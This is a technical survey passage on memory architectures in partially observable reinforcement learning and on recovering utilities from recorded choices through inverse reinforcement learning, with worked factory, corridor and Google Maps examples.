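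Neither of the two recurrent networks, the GRU and the LRU, is better on every task. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, trained both on POPGym, a collection of small memory tasks. On a medium-difficulty task of repeating the first observation, the GRU scored 0.66 and the LRU scored −0.50, the same as a network without memory. On one of repeating the observation from a fixed number of steps back, the LRU scored a perfect 1.00 and the GRU scored −0.39.

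A transformer stores a record of every past step and, for each decision, computes how much weight to give each record. This avoids compressing the past into one vector, but the store keeps growing. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), it grows by 6 KB per step, reaching about 5 GB after a day at ten decisions per second. Wang, Xue and colleagues compared this transformer with a GRU, a sliding window of 40 records and their own hybrid, Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM). RSM is a transformer that sees up to 32 recent records and a summary of four vectors, which it rewrites every 32 steps.

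Every network was trained on tasks of at most 500 steps and then run for 4,000. In one task the agent repeatedly looks for a key and a door in the same dark room, and in the other it repeatedly looks for three goals in the same hidden maze.

| Memory | Storage after 4,000 steps | Doors in a 500-step task | Doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps | Maze goals in the last 500 of 4,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
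| Full-history transformer | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Sliding window | 246.1 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| RSM | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |

The transformer reached almost no goals in the maze, even with every record of it available. It had never trained on histories that long, so the result is stronger evidence about extrapolation than about storage. Wiping the transformer's memory before each attempt didn't prevent the decline, so clutter from old attempts is not the full explanation. The sliding window also encountered positions it hadn't been trained on in the long runs, so its collapse there doesn't show how much the forgotten records mattered. The 500-step scores are a cleaner comparison, and on those the window was clearly worse than RSM in the dark room but not in the maze.

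### Keeping information and assigning credit

Suppose the factory's light flashes once, 100 steps before the operator has to decide. The network must retain the colour until then. If the light flashes only when the operator first presses a test button, the network must also learn that pressing the button raised the reward 100 steps later, which is a problem of credit assignment.

Attention gives a transformer direct access to the old colour when it makes a decision, but Q-learning's one-step temporal-difference targets still carry the reward back towards the button one step at a time. Pressing the button also brings no benefit until the network has learned to use the colour, so early experience doesn't reinforce pressing it.

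Ni and colleagues tried to separate these two abilities in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023). Bhethanabhotla and colleagues summarise the result as showing that transformers capture memory effectively but cannot correctly assign credit to past actions. That fits the mechanism above, though a single result may not hold for every training method. Many memory tests can't reveal this weakness. In the T-shaped maze that Wang, Xue and colleagues used, for example, the cue appears at the first step whatever the agent does, and the transformer, the GRU and RSM all had a 100% success rate.

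A network that learns what to store also faces a credit assignment problem, because storing something helps only when a later decision uses it. In a card-counting task, RSM answered 98.9% of questions correctly when training could use later errors to adjust each summary. Blocking this error signal at every rewrite of the summary reduced accuracy to 91.4%, and removing the carried summary reduced it to 68.0%.

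### Does the task need a memory?

A higher score from a recurrent network doesn't show that its memory helped. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for some simulated walking robots, a recurrent network that saw only positions beat a memoryless network that saw the full state. The recurrent layers must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the function easier to learn.

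Their benchmark, POBAX, therefore includes a task only if more information about the state leads to a higher return. They train one agent on the ordinary observations without memory to set a floor for the return, and another with more state information to set a ceiling. They call a task memory-improvable if there is a gap between the two. The tasks include mazes in which the agent sees only a 3 × 2 patch in front of it, robots that sense only velocities, and a survival game with the inventory cropped out of the picture.

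The choice of ceiling matters a great deal. In the factory with two readings, an operator who could see the wear would earn 0.6 per machine, while a memoryless learner would earn 0.2. Perfect memory of both lights raises earnings only to 0.217, which closes about 4% of the gap. Tao and colleagues recognise that agents often cannot reach the ceiling set by full observability. For Battleship, where the agent sees only whether its last shot hit, they instead used the average score of a policy computed from beliefs about where the ships are. For the survival game, they used a transformer that could see the inventory.

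Tao and colleagues tested a GRU, a GRU with an extra loss that compares two value estimates, and a transformer. All three used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. Over 30 runs per task, all three scored above the memoryless agent and below the agent with more information. They conclude that the gains most likely come from handling missing information.

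That is probably right for most of the tasks, but the agents being compared don't always use the same kind of network. In RockSample, a rover checks rocks with a noisy sensor and collects the good ones. The ceiling agent for this task was recurrent, because a recurrent network learned better even when its input contained the latest reading for every rock. Part of the gap between it and the memoryless agent may therefore come from the architecture.

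Tuning also makes the results harder to compare. In one maze, running 256 copies of the environment in parallel instead of 64 improved the results, even though the total experience was the same. Tao and colleagues left a third maze out of the benchmark because exploring it was too hard for all three methods. When Bhethanabhotla and colleagues replaced the GRU with unitary networks, the best of these earned about twice the GRU's return on the smaller RockSample task. But they tuned their own networks and used the published settings for the GRU. They also couldn't reproduce POBAX's results on the survival game.

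### A memory that never trains

Wang, He and Jin asked whether the recurrent part of a network needs to be trained. They gave a GRU or an LRU random weights, froze them, and trained everything else: the layer that feeds the memory, a "mixing" layer after each recurrent unit, and the layers that turn the result into Q-values or a policy.

This can work because the readout only needs the memory to differ between histories that call for different actions. Suppose a memory halves its contents at each step and then adds 1 for red or subtracts 1 for green. After two lights it holds 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5, a different number for each sequence. A trained readout can assign the right Q-value to each number, even though nobody designed the numbers to represent beliefs.

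They used PQN, a form of Q-learning without a replay buffer, on 18 POPGym settings (six tasks at three levels of difficulty) and on four games with image input. They used PPO on seven robot-control settings and on a recall test in which the agent sees one bit and must report it after a delay.

| Test | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPGym, average return | 0.435 | 0.386 | 0.458 | 0.464 |
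| Image games, average return | 0.676 | 0.643 | 0.624 | 0.694 |
| Robot control, average return | 842.8 | 772.9 | 831.9 | 791.8 |
| Longest delay with perfect recall | 128 steps | 128 steps | 512 steps | 256 steps |

These averages make freezing look safer than it is. In six of the 18 POPGym settings, a network without memory scored within 0.1 of the best recurrent network. In another four, all the recurrent networks scored essentially the maximum. Only the other eight settings could reveal a difference.

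The frozen GRU did much worse on some individual tasks. Its score fell from 1.00 to 0.70 on the hardest version of balancing a pole without seeing velocities, and from 900 to 680 on a running robot that sensed only positions. On catching a ball in a cup with only velocities visible, it fell from 970 to 677, with a standard deviation of 467 over ten runs. Seven normal runs and three complete failures would produce almost exactly those figures, so the low average may come from occasional failed runs rather than a uniformly weaker memory.

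The frozen LRU's advantage on the image games may also be due to the learning rate rather than to freezing, since the rate started six times as high for the frozen networks as for the trained ones.

According to the paper's abstract, the frozen agents use "less than half the number of trainable parameters" of their fully trained counterparts. In the paper's table, freezing reduces the number by 70% for the GRU and 61% for the LRU with PQN, and by 57% for the GRU and 47% for the LRU with PPO. The abstract is wrong about the LRU with PPO, which still trains 597,253 of its 1,123,589 parameters, or 53%.

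Counting is a more serious gap in the evidence. Wang, He and Jin cite Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues (2023), who found that agents with frozen recurrent networks failed three tasks that required accumulating or counting evidence. Wang, He and Jin's own experiments don't overturn that result. They left out POPGym's card-counting task because of software bugs, and on a version with images all four networks scored only between 0.26 and 0.31.

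The halving memory suggests why counting could be hard. After ten lights, its one number has to represent any of 1,024 possible sequences, and the first light contributes only 1/512 as much as the last. To recover the number of red lights, a readout has to map each of those sequences to the right count. Real frozen networks have hundreds of components with different decay rates, which should help. But the factory's belief depends on this count, so a designer who freezes the memory should test it on long sequences of lights.

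### When a summary is good enough

A memory doesn't have to preserve the whole belief to support good decisions. What matters, as in Seyedsalehi and colleagues' bound, is how well it predicts the next reward and its own next contents. If it does so exactly, it is an information state, and if it does so with bounded errors, it is an approximate information state. Let z be the summary of history h, r̂ the reward predicted from z, and P̂ the predicted distribution of the next summary z′. The two conditions are

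|E[r | h,a] − r̂(z,a)| ≤ ε

distance between P(z′ | h,a) and P̂(z′ | z,a) ≤ δ

for every history and action. The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Both conditions are necessary. A memory that never changes predicts its own next contents perfectly, but it may be useless for predicting rewards.

Suppose the agent plans with these predictions as if they were exact, and let κ be the difference between the highest and lowest values it calculates. At each step, the error in the reward adds at most ε and the error in the next summary adds at most γδκ. Summing over all future steps, with discounting, gives

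α = (ε + γδκ) / (1 − γ)

The calculated values are within α of the best achievable values and within α of what the agent's policy earns. The policy therefore earns at most 2α less than the best achievable.

The bound is often very loose. If the factory's memory holds only the second light, its largest reward error is 0.72, because it predicts −0.8 for running the machine after green then red, when the true value is −0.08. Nothing happens after the decision, so the bound allows a loss of twice that error, or 1.44. The largest actual loss is 0.08, from running the machine after red then green.

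The bound is even looser for long horizons. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the errors are ε = δ = 0.01 and κ is as large as possible, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, but the loss can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. The two conditions are therefore more useful as training targets than for certifying that a finished memory is good.

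### Reading the belief out of the memory

If a test problem is small enough to compute exact beliefs, a tester can check the agent's memory directly. The tester runs the trained agent, records its memory vector and the exact belief at every step, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the belief from the vector. The probe's accuracy on new histories indicates how much of the belief it can extract from the memory. Repeating this test at several points in the agent's training shows whether the probe's accuracy and the agent's return rise together.

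Lambrechts made this comparison with mutual information instead of probe accuracy. Mutual information measures how much knowing the memory vector reduces uncertainty about the belief, and a separate neural network estimated it. The agents were recurrent Q-networks tested in T-shaped mazes, where exact beliefs are available, and in Mountain Hike, where a particle filter approximated them. Although the networks were trained only to predict Q-values, their memories came to hold more information about the relevant part of the belief as they learned. Agents whose memories reached higher mutual information with it also earned higher returns.

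Mutual information also counts information that the rest of the network may be unable to use. In the factory example, the halving memory determines the belief exactly, even after ten lights, so it has as much mutual information with the belief as the log-odds total does. But a simple probe would recover the belief far more easily from the log-odds total.

A probe that recovers the belief from a trained network should also be tested on an untrained one. The frozen memories held useful information without training, so a probe might also recover the belief from a network with random weights. A powerful probe might even do most of the filtering itself.

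A probe may be able to read the belief from the memory even if the network doesn't use it. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the memory and seeing how the decisions change. Wang, Xue and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the card counts from RSM's summary almost perfectly. They then erased the summary at every rewrite, and accuracy fell well below that of a network trained without one. When they inserted a summary from a different room, the agent's next attempt tended to go first to where the key lay in that other room. In the factory, the equivalent test is to give the network the memory of a red light after it has seen green, and check whether its value for running drops from 0.4 to −0.8.

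A network can hold a correct belief and use it, yet still learn the wrong values. Suppose a faulty sensor records −0.5 instead of −2 whenever a worn machine runs. After a red light, the memory can hold the correct belief, a 0.6 probability of wear, but the network learns that running is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1, and it runs the machine. A probe for wear would miss this error, which would show up only if the values were tested against what the owner wants.

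Correcting the reward later may not be enough, because training can remove information from the agent's memory that was irrelevant to the old reward. Lambrechts found that mutual information between the memory and variables irrelevant to the task fell during training. Suppose a camera briefly shows a cracked guard, but the reward doesn't depend on injuries or anything else the crack affects. A memory that drops the crack can still satisfy both conditions for an information state exactly. If the owner then adds a penalty for injuries, the network's memory and values both need retraining before the agent can avoid them.

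## Estimating a utility from recorded choices

Often there is a log of what people did but no record of the rewards. The factory might have years of entries that give the colour of the light and whether the operator ran or replaced the machine. A learner with only this log has to work backwards, first from choices to Q-values and then from Q-values to utilities.

### Why choices follow a softmax

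An operator who always took the action with the higher Q-value would run every machine after green and replace every machine after red. We could tell from the log which Q-value was higher but not by how much, since utilities of 100 and −200 would produce the same entries as 1 and −2. Real operators sometimes take the action with the lower Q-value, and how often they do so indicates the size of the difference.

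Economists explain the inconsistency with preference shocks. In the model that Rawat and Rust describe, each action's payoff includes a shock ε(a) that the operator knows but the observer doesn't. For example, the replacement crew may be busy one day, and a large order may be due another day. The operator takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so the choice looks random only to the observer.

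The standard model gives the shocks an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, in which a shock is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/σ − κ)). The noise scale σ sets how large the shocks tend to be, and the constant κ, about 0.577, makes their average zero. The best payoff is below x only if every action's payoff is, so one multiplies the probabilities for the separate actions:

P(max_a [Q(s,a) + ε(a)] ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−(x − V(s))/σ − κ)), with V(s) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

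The best payoff therefore has the same distribution as a single shock, moved up by V(s), and its average is V(s). A similar calculation gives the probability that a particular action is the best one:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

This is the softmax choice rule, which economists call the multinomial logit. If the operator will face fresh shocks at the next decision, the value of arriving in state s′ is V(s′), so the Q-values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

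Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

It differs from the ordinary equation only in using V(s′) instead of the largest Q-value in s′. As σ approaches 0, V(s′) approaches that maximum.

These assumptions are justified largely by their convenience. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed shocks give no such formulas and require much more computation. The model also assumes that shocks don't persist from one decision to the next, except through the state. An order that keeps the operator under pressure all week violates this assumption.

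### Shock, bonus or mistake

Machine learning researchers reached the same formulas by adding a bonus for randomness. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that receives σH(π) on top of its utility at every step, where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of its choice probabilities. Entropy is 0 for a certain choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent maximises

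Σ_a π(a) [Q(s,a) − σ log π(a)]

The best π is the softmax, and the maximum is V(s). So, for the same utility, dynamic discrete choice with extreme value shocks gives the same choice probabilities as inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) remark in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that the two fields reached this result by completely different analyses.

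In the factory after a green light, the Q-values are 0.4 for running and 0 for replacing. With σ = 1, the softmax probability of running the machine is 59.9%, and V = log(e^0.4 + 1) = 0.913. This value is the sum of the average Q-value of the chosen action, 0.240, and the entropy, 0.673. An economist interprets the entropy term as the average shock attached to the chosen action. This average is 0.513 when the operator runs the machine and 0.913 when the operator replaces it, because the less attractive action needs a larger shock to be chosen.

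Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, instead treats the noise as error. The difference matters if the factory is considering a rule that operators must run every machine after green. If the shocks are real reasons, the rule lowers the average payoff from 0.913 to 0.4, because operators can no longer respond to busy crews and urgent orders. If they are mistakes, the rule raises the payoff from 0.240 to 0.4. The log of choices after green is identical in both cases. Rawat and Rust doubt the literal version of the entropy bonus, since it is unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

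### From log-odds to utilities

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominator, which leaves

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = σ log[π(a|s) / π(a′|s)]

Suppose that in the log, operators run 59.9% of machines after green and 31.0% after red. With σ = 1, the value of running minus the value of replacing is log(0.599/0.401) = 0.4 after green and log(0.310/0.690) = −0.8 after red. If replacing is worth 0, these differences are the Q-values of running calculated earlier from the factory's beliefs and utilities. With 100 entries after green, the estimate of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.2.

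Choices determine these differences only relative to the noise. With σ = 2, the same percentages would give differences of 0.8 and −1.6, so researchers usually set σ to 1, which fixes the unit of utility. To get from the Q-values to the utilities of running good and worn machines, they would also need to know what the operators believed about the wear.

Most decisions also affect later ones. Suppose the factory installs a window that makes the wear visible, and operators now keep machines from day to day. A good machine that runs has a 20% chance of being worn the next day, and a worn machine stays worn. A replacement is worn with probability 0.4, as before. The discount factor is 0.9 and σ is 1. The operators run 77.9% of good machines and 5.82% of worn ones.

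The log-odds now mix utility with the future, so the observer needs the difference between V(good) and V(worn). The softmax rule implies that log π(replace|s) = Q(s,replace) − V(s). If replacing has utility 0 whether the old machine is good or worn, Q(s,replace) is also the same for both, because the old machine leaves the factory either way. Subtracting gives

V(good) − V(worn) = log(0.942/0.221) = 1.45

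Running a good machine rather than replacing it raises the chance of having a good machine the next day by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.45 = 0.26. Running a worn machine gives up a 60% chance of a good one, a loss of 0.78. Removing these amounts from the log-odds leaves the utilities.

| Machine | Share run | Log-odds of running | Part due to the future | Utility of running |
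| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 77.9% | 1.26 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Worn | 5.82% | −2.78 | −0.78 | −2.00 |

Assuming that operators ignore the future would have given estimates of 1.26 and −2.78. Treating the noise as error, and so using the ordinary maximum in place of V, would have given 1.03 and −2.10.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. For known transitions, discount factor and noise scale, and any function V one cares to choose, exactly one utility function produces the observed choices:

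r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The choices alone don't determine V, which has one free number per state. The factory has four unknown utilities but only two observed percentages. Setting the utility of replacing to 0 in both states supplies the other two numbers, but if that assumption is wrong, the recovered utilities can be wrong too.

### Solving the decision problem inside the search

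When there are many states, some will appear in the log only once or not at all. Researchers then usually write the utility as a formula r_θ(s,a) with a manageable number of parameters θ, and look for the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm does this directly. An outer loop sets θ, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for that θ, and the softmax gives the probability of every recorded choice. The outer loop then adjusts θ and repeats. This uses the data efficiently, but the inner loop takes a lot of computation. Repeatedly substituting the current values into the equation reduces the error by only 1% per round when γ = 0.99, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 rounds. Newton's method needs few rounds, but each requires a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states. For the machine with 20 parts and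 a million states, that is about 10¹⁸ operations per round for each value of θ.

Su and Judd proposed letting an optimiser adjust θ and the Q-values together, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint. They reported that this was much faster than the rival method, which Rust invented, but Rawat and Rust attribute the gain to the slow inner loop used for the rival method in the comparison. When that loop uses Newton's method, the two methods take roughly the same time.

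### Using the choices to skip the inner loop

In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed how to avoid solving the decision problem for every θ. The log already records how operators behave in later states, so the observer can first estimate their choice probabilities and then calculate future values from them. The calculation for the factory with a window used this approach to obtain V(good) − V(worn) from two percentages.

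The method is fastest when the utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as output, repair costs and injuries, and only the weights are unknown. The observer calculates the expected discounted total of each feature under the estimated behaviour, and does the same for the shocks, whose average for a chosen action is −σ log π(a|s). With K features, this requires solving K + 1 systems of linear equations once. Every Q-value is then a weighted sum of known numbers, so the observer can estimate the weights with an ordinary logit regression.

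The drawback is sensitivity to errors in the estimated probabilities, especially for rare choices. Suppose the factory's log covers 100 days with a worn machine. Operators might easily have run it on 4 of those days or on 8, which would make the estimated utility of running it −2.38 or −1.67. If they never ran it, the estimate would be minus infinity.

Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this sensitivity by repeating the procedure. Their estimator replaces the raw frequencies with choice probabilities computed from the fitted utility, then fits the utility again. If the repetitions converge, they give the same answer as the nested algorithm applied to the choice data, usually with less computation. All these versions still need the transition probabilities and a list of states short enough to work through.

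### Maximum entropy and adversarial training

Ziebart and colleagues instead looked for the behaviour that matches the average features of the recorded trajectories but is otherwise as random as possible. Their algorithm computes soft values backwards from the end of a task, then works forwards to find how often the resulting policy would visit each state. It raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the records than in the policy's behaviour, and lowers the weight of any that is less common.

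Their first version, from 2008, measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes randomness that the agent doesn't control. Osa and colleagues explain the resulting bias. Suppose running a machine gives a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability and replacing it gives 0. The 2008 version weights each trajectory by the probability of its chance outcomes times the exponential of its reward. Running gets a weight of 0.5e² + 0.5e⁻² = 3.76 and replacing gets 1, so the model predicts that operators run the machine 79% of the time, even though both actions have an average reward of 0. Someone who used this model on operators who run the machine half the time would wrongly conclude that they dislike running it.

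Ziebart's later version counts only the entropy of the actions, given what the agent has seen so far, and predicts 50% in this example. It fits the same softmax model as the econometric likelihood search and also has to solve the soft Bellman equation at each step, so starting from entropy instead of likelihood doesn't reduce the computation. Guided cost learning, a deep-learning version, reduces it by sampling trajectories and improving the policy only slightly between updates of the reward network.

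Adversarial methods also do without a transition model. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator network is trained to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner is trained to fool it. This requires new experience in the environment, and training is unstable because the two networks are updated in alternation, each in response to the other. GAIL can imitate well but is a poor way to recover a utility, because if training succeeds perfectly, the discriminator outputs one half for every state-action pair and no longer ranks actions.

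Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) gives the discriminator a score of the form

g(s,a) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

so that h can absorb the effects of the future and leave the utility in g. Rawat and Rust report an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs after training. The GAIL ant failed completely, while a new policy trained on the AIRL reward learned to crawl. However, the proof that g recovers the utility, up to a constant, requires deterministic transitions and a utility that doesn't depend on the action. The second condition fails in the factory, where running and replacing the same machine have different utilities.

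### Training a Q-network on choices

A Q-network trained directly on the log needs neither a separate policy nor a discriminator, because the softmax turns its outputs into choice probabilities and the soft Bellman equation turns them into utilities. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train such a network to maximise

E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γ E V(s′))] − (1 − γ) E_start[V(s₀)]

The expression inside φ is the utility that the Q-values imply. The first term increases as the network gives recorded choices a higher utility, and the second keeps the network from raising every value. For a single decision with φ(x) = x, the objective is the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), the log-probability of the recorded choices. The objective has a single peak as a function of the Q-values, though not necessarily as a function of a neural network's weights.

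In practice φ also includes a penalty, as in φ(x) = x − αx². The penalty determines which utility is selected when several fit equally well. With a very small α in the original factory, the method correctly recovers the differences of 0.4 and −0.8. But the penalty makes the average utility of recorded choices zero for each colour of light, so replacing a machine gets a utility of −0.24 after green and 0.25 after red, a difference that nothing in the log supports.

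Garg and colleagues report Atari scores 3 to 7 times those of earlier methods, using a third as many environment steps. They also report a high correlation between the implied rewards and the true ones. This is encouraging, but the correlation would be just as high if the method doubled every implied reward or added 10 to each.

In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020) use the log-odds more directly. They first train a classifier to predict the expert's choices. Then they compute the rewards backwards from the end of the task, subtracting the discounted future value from each action's log-probability at each state. If the task has no clear end, they repeat the calculation until it converges. For large problems, they train separate networks on recorded transitions to estimate the reward, the Q-values and the future part of the Q-values. They report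 that their method ran up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum-entropy methods on a standard test, and that it changed lanes competently in a driving simulator after training on data equivalent to 30 minutes of demonstrations.

They also overstate the method when they say it can recover the true reward function. Their equations for a state still hold if the same number is added to every reward in that state, so the level of the rewards has to come from something other than the choices. Their Q-values use the ordinary maximum, so the method treats noise in the choices as error. Applied to people with real preference shocks, it would make the same small mistake that gave 1.03 and −2.10 in the factory example.

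Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combine temporal-difference learning with Hotz and Miller's two steps. Rawat and Rust describe the method as first estimating the discounted feature totals from recorded transitions, without modelling p(s′|s,a), and then fitting the weights in the softmax. A final correction makes the weights less sensitive to errors in the first step. The method uses the data less efficiently than a likelihood search that has the right formula for the transitions, but Adusumilli and Eckardt report that it outperforms that search once the transition model becomes rich enough. Like the other methods that learn from recorded transitions alone, it assumes that people's beliefs about what follows an action match what actually follows.

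### When temporal-difference error distorts the utility

Minimising the squared temporal-difference error directly introduces a bias caused by the variance of the next state's value. Deep Q-learning uses target networks to remove this bias. If the bias remains, a learner that has to infer the rewards can mistake part of the future value for utility.

Suppose a learner in the factory with a window has matched the choice percentages exactly. To find V(good) − V(worn), it adjusts the two values until Q(s,replace) agrees as closely as possible with γV(s′) in the recorded replacements, half of which replaced a good machine. The correct difference is 1.45. But 40% of the new machines arrive worn, so V(s′) varies between records, and the learner can reduce its squared error by moving the two values closer together. Even with more data of the same kind, the error is smallest at a difference of 0.82,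 which gives utilities of 1.11 and −2.34 instead of 1 and −2.

One remedy is to train a second network to predict the average of V(s′) after each action. The learner can then estimate the variance and subtract it. GLADIUS (Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this while fitting the recorded choices, and uses an action with a known utility to set the levels. Rawat and Rust report that GLADIUS's error provably shrinks with more training and more data if the networks can represent the true values. Adding the second network means training must maximize over one set of weights and minimize over another, which takes more computation.

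Freezing the target, as in deep Q-learning, also works. Adusumilli and Eckardt do this for utilities that aren't weighted sums of features, which requires solving a series of prediction problems. For weighted sums, they use a semi-gradient method, which finds weights that make the temporal-difference errors uncorrelated with the features. This method has a closed-form solution, but the researcher has to choose the features that approximate the values.

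None of these corrections supplies information about actions people never take. Kang and colleagues point out that GAIL and IQ-Learn control the Bellman error only where the expert goes, which leaves the Q-values elsewhere undetermined.

### Route choice in Google Maps

According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application is to Google Maps. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, treated each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, which gave about 200 million states. They inferred a reward for each turn from 110 million recorded trips and tested the result on another 10 million.

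The researchers decided against learning Q-values because a Q-value depends on the destination. A table of Q-values would need separate entries for each of the 200 million possible destinations, whereas one set of rewards works for all of them. Google can calculate the rewards in advance and then use a fast algorithm to find routes.

Without discounting, the soft Bellman equation may have no finite solution on a road network. If every junction offers two ways onward, each step doubles the number of possible paths and multiplies each path's weight by e^r, where r is the reward for that step. The total weight is finite only if 2e^r < 1, so each step must carry a penalty greater than ln 2, or about 0.69. This is also the entropy bonus for a random choice between two roads. If the penalty is smaller, the model's ideal driver keeps wandering to collect the bonus and never arrives. Barnes and colleagues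 saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero.

Their own algorithm uses soft values for the first H steps and assumes the single best route after that. The version with H = 10 was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. They also divided the world into regions and merged road segments that offered no choice. The final training run still took 1.4 GPU-years.

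The reported 16 to 24% improvement in route quality is a relative gain in how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the driver took. The baseline is travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for driving worldwide, a 16% gain, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a group of nine test cities, a 24% gain. The average overlap between recommended and actual driving routes rose less, from 0.691 to 0.721.

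Most of this gain doesn't depend on the new algorithm. In the test cities, the algorithm beat the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method by only 0.23 percentage points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122. Barnes and colleagues call both differences significant, but neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. They argue their test is conservative because both methods were tested on the same trips.

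The drivers were using the app's navigation on these trips, so some of the recorded choices may be the app's earlier suggestions, which they followed without preferring them.

Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual road segments, and only 144,000 belong to the neural network. In the test cities, the new algorithm matched 46.3% of driving routes with the neural network alone, 49.3% with a linear model plus the adjustments, and 50.3% with the network plus the adjustments.

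Some of the largest adjustments correct errors in the map. The map marked a segment of one road in Nottingham as private because of a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers went through it. The model fitted their behaviour by giving that segment a large positive adjustment, as if drivers especially liked it. If someone corrected the map and left the adjustment in place, the model would overrate the road, although drivers' preferences had not changed.

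## Different utilities that explain the same choices

The adjustment for the road in Nottingham reproduced the drivers' choices for the wrong reason. Mistakes like this can happen with any log of choices, even if the log is unlimited and everyone involved can see the full state. This section assumes that they can, so none of the ambiguity comes from hidden information.

### When every choice is exactly optimal

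If people always take the action with the highest Q-value, a constant utility explains any log of their actions, because every action is then equally good. Cao and colleagues mention another degenerate answer, which gives a positive utility to each recorded action and 0 to every other action. They allow any positive numbers, but the recorded actions are guaranteed to have the highest Q-values only if the numbers are equal. For example, someone whose recorded action is to stay put for a utility of 0.01 a day would do better to give up one day's utility to reach a state where the recorded action gives 100 a day.

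Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, chose the utility that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the log contains no evidence for that utility over the others that explain the same choices.

Softmax choice rules out the constant utility in most cases. If every state offers the same number of actions, someone with a constant utility would choose all of them equally often, which is rare in real logs. However, a large family of other utilities still fits the observed choices.

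### Potential shaping

Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and change the utility to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

This change is called potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. It subtracts h(s) from the utility when the decision maker leaves state s and adds the discounted value of h(s′) when they arrive in s′. The subtraction of h(s′) when they leave s′ cancels that addition. Over a long trajectory, only the first subtraction, h(s), remains, and it is the same whichever action they take.

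The soft Bellman equation gives the same result. Suppose that the new Q-values are Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − h(s). Subtracting h(s) from every Q-value in a state lowers the soft value by the same amount, so V′(s) = V(s) − h(s). The right-hand side of the equation is then

r(s,a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s) + γ E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

The terms in h(s′) cancel, so the assumed Q-values are correct. Differences between Q-values in the same state stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too.

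Cao and colleagues' formula implies that any two utilities that fit the same choices differ by potential shaping, where h is the difference between their value functions. So if the transitions, the discount factor and the noise scale are known, shaping is the only source of ambiguity.

One member of this family is especially simple. If h is the value function V, the new utility is r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), which equals Q(s,a) − V(s). With a noise scale of 1, that is

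r′(s,a) = log π(a|s)

When the utility is log π, the log of the probability of each action, the value function is 0 everywhere, so a person with this utility has no reason to think about the future. Anyone can compute log π from choice percentages without knowing the transitions or the discount factor, and it reproduces any behaviour perfectly as long as every action has a positive probability.

### What happens when the world changes

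Suppose people enter a corridor and turn left or right. Left leads to a café worth 2, right leads to an empty room worth 0, and the visit ends there. The discount factor is 0.5 and the noise scale is 1. Turning left has a Q-value of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and turning right has a Q-value of 0, so people turn left with probability e/(e + 1), or 73.1%. Then the café and the room swap places.

| | True utility | log π |
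| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning left | 0 | −0.313 |
| Turning right | 0 | −1.313 |
| Being in the café | 2 | 0 |
| Being in the empty room | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted share turning left, before the swap | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Predicted share turning left, after the swap | 26.9% | 73.1% |

No amount of data from before the swap can distinguish these utilities. After the swap, log π gives the wrong prediction, and a robot that fetches things for people by maximising log π would keep turning left into the empty room.

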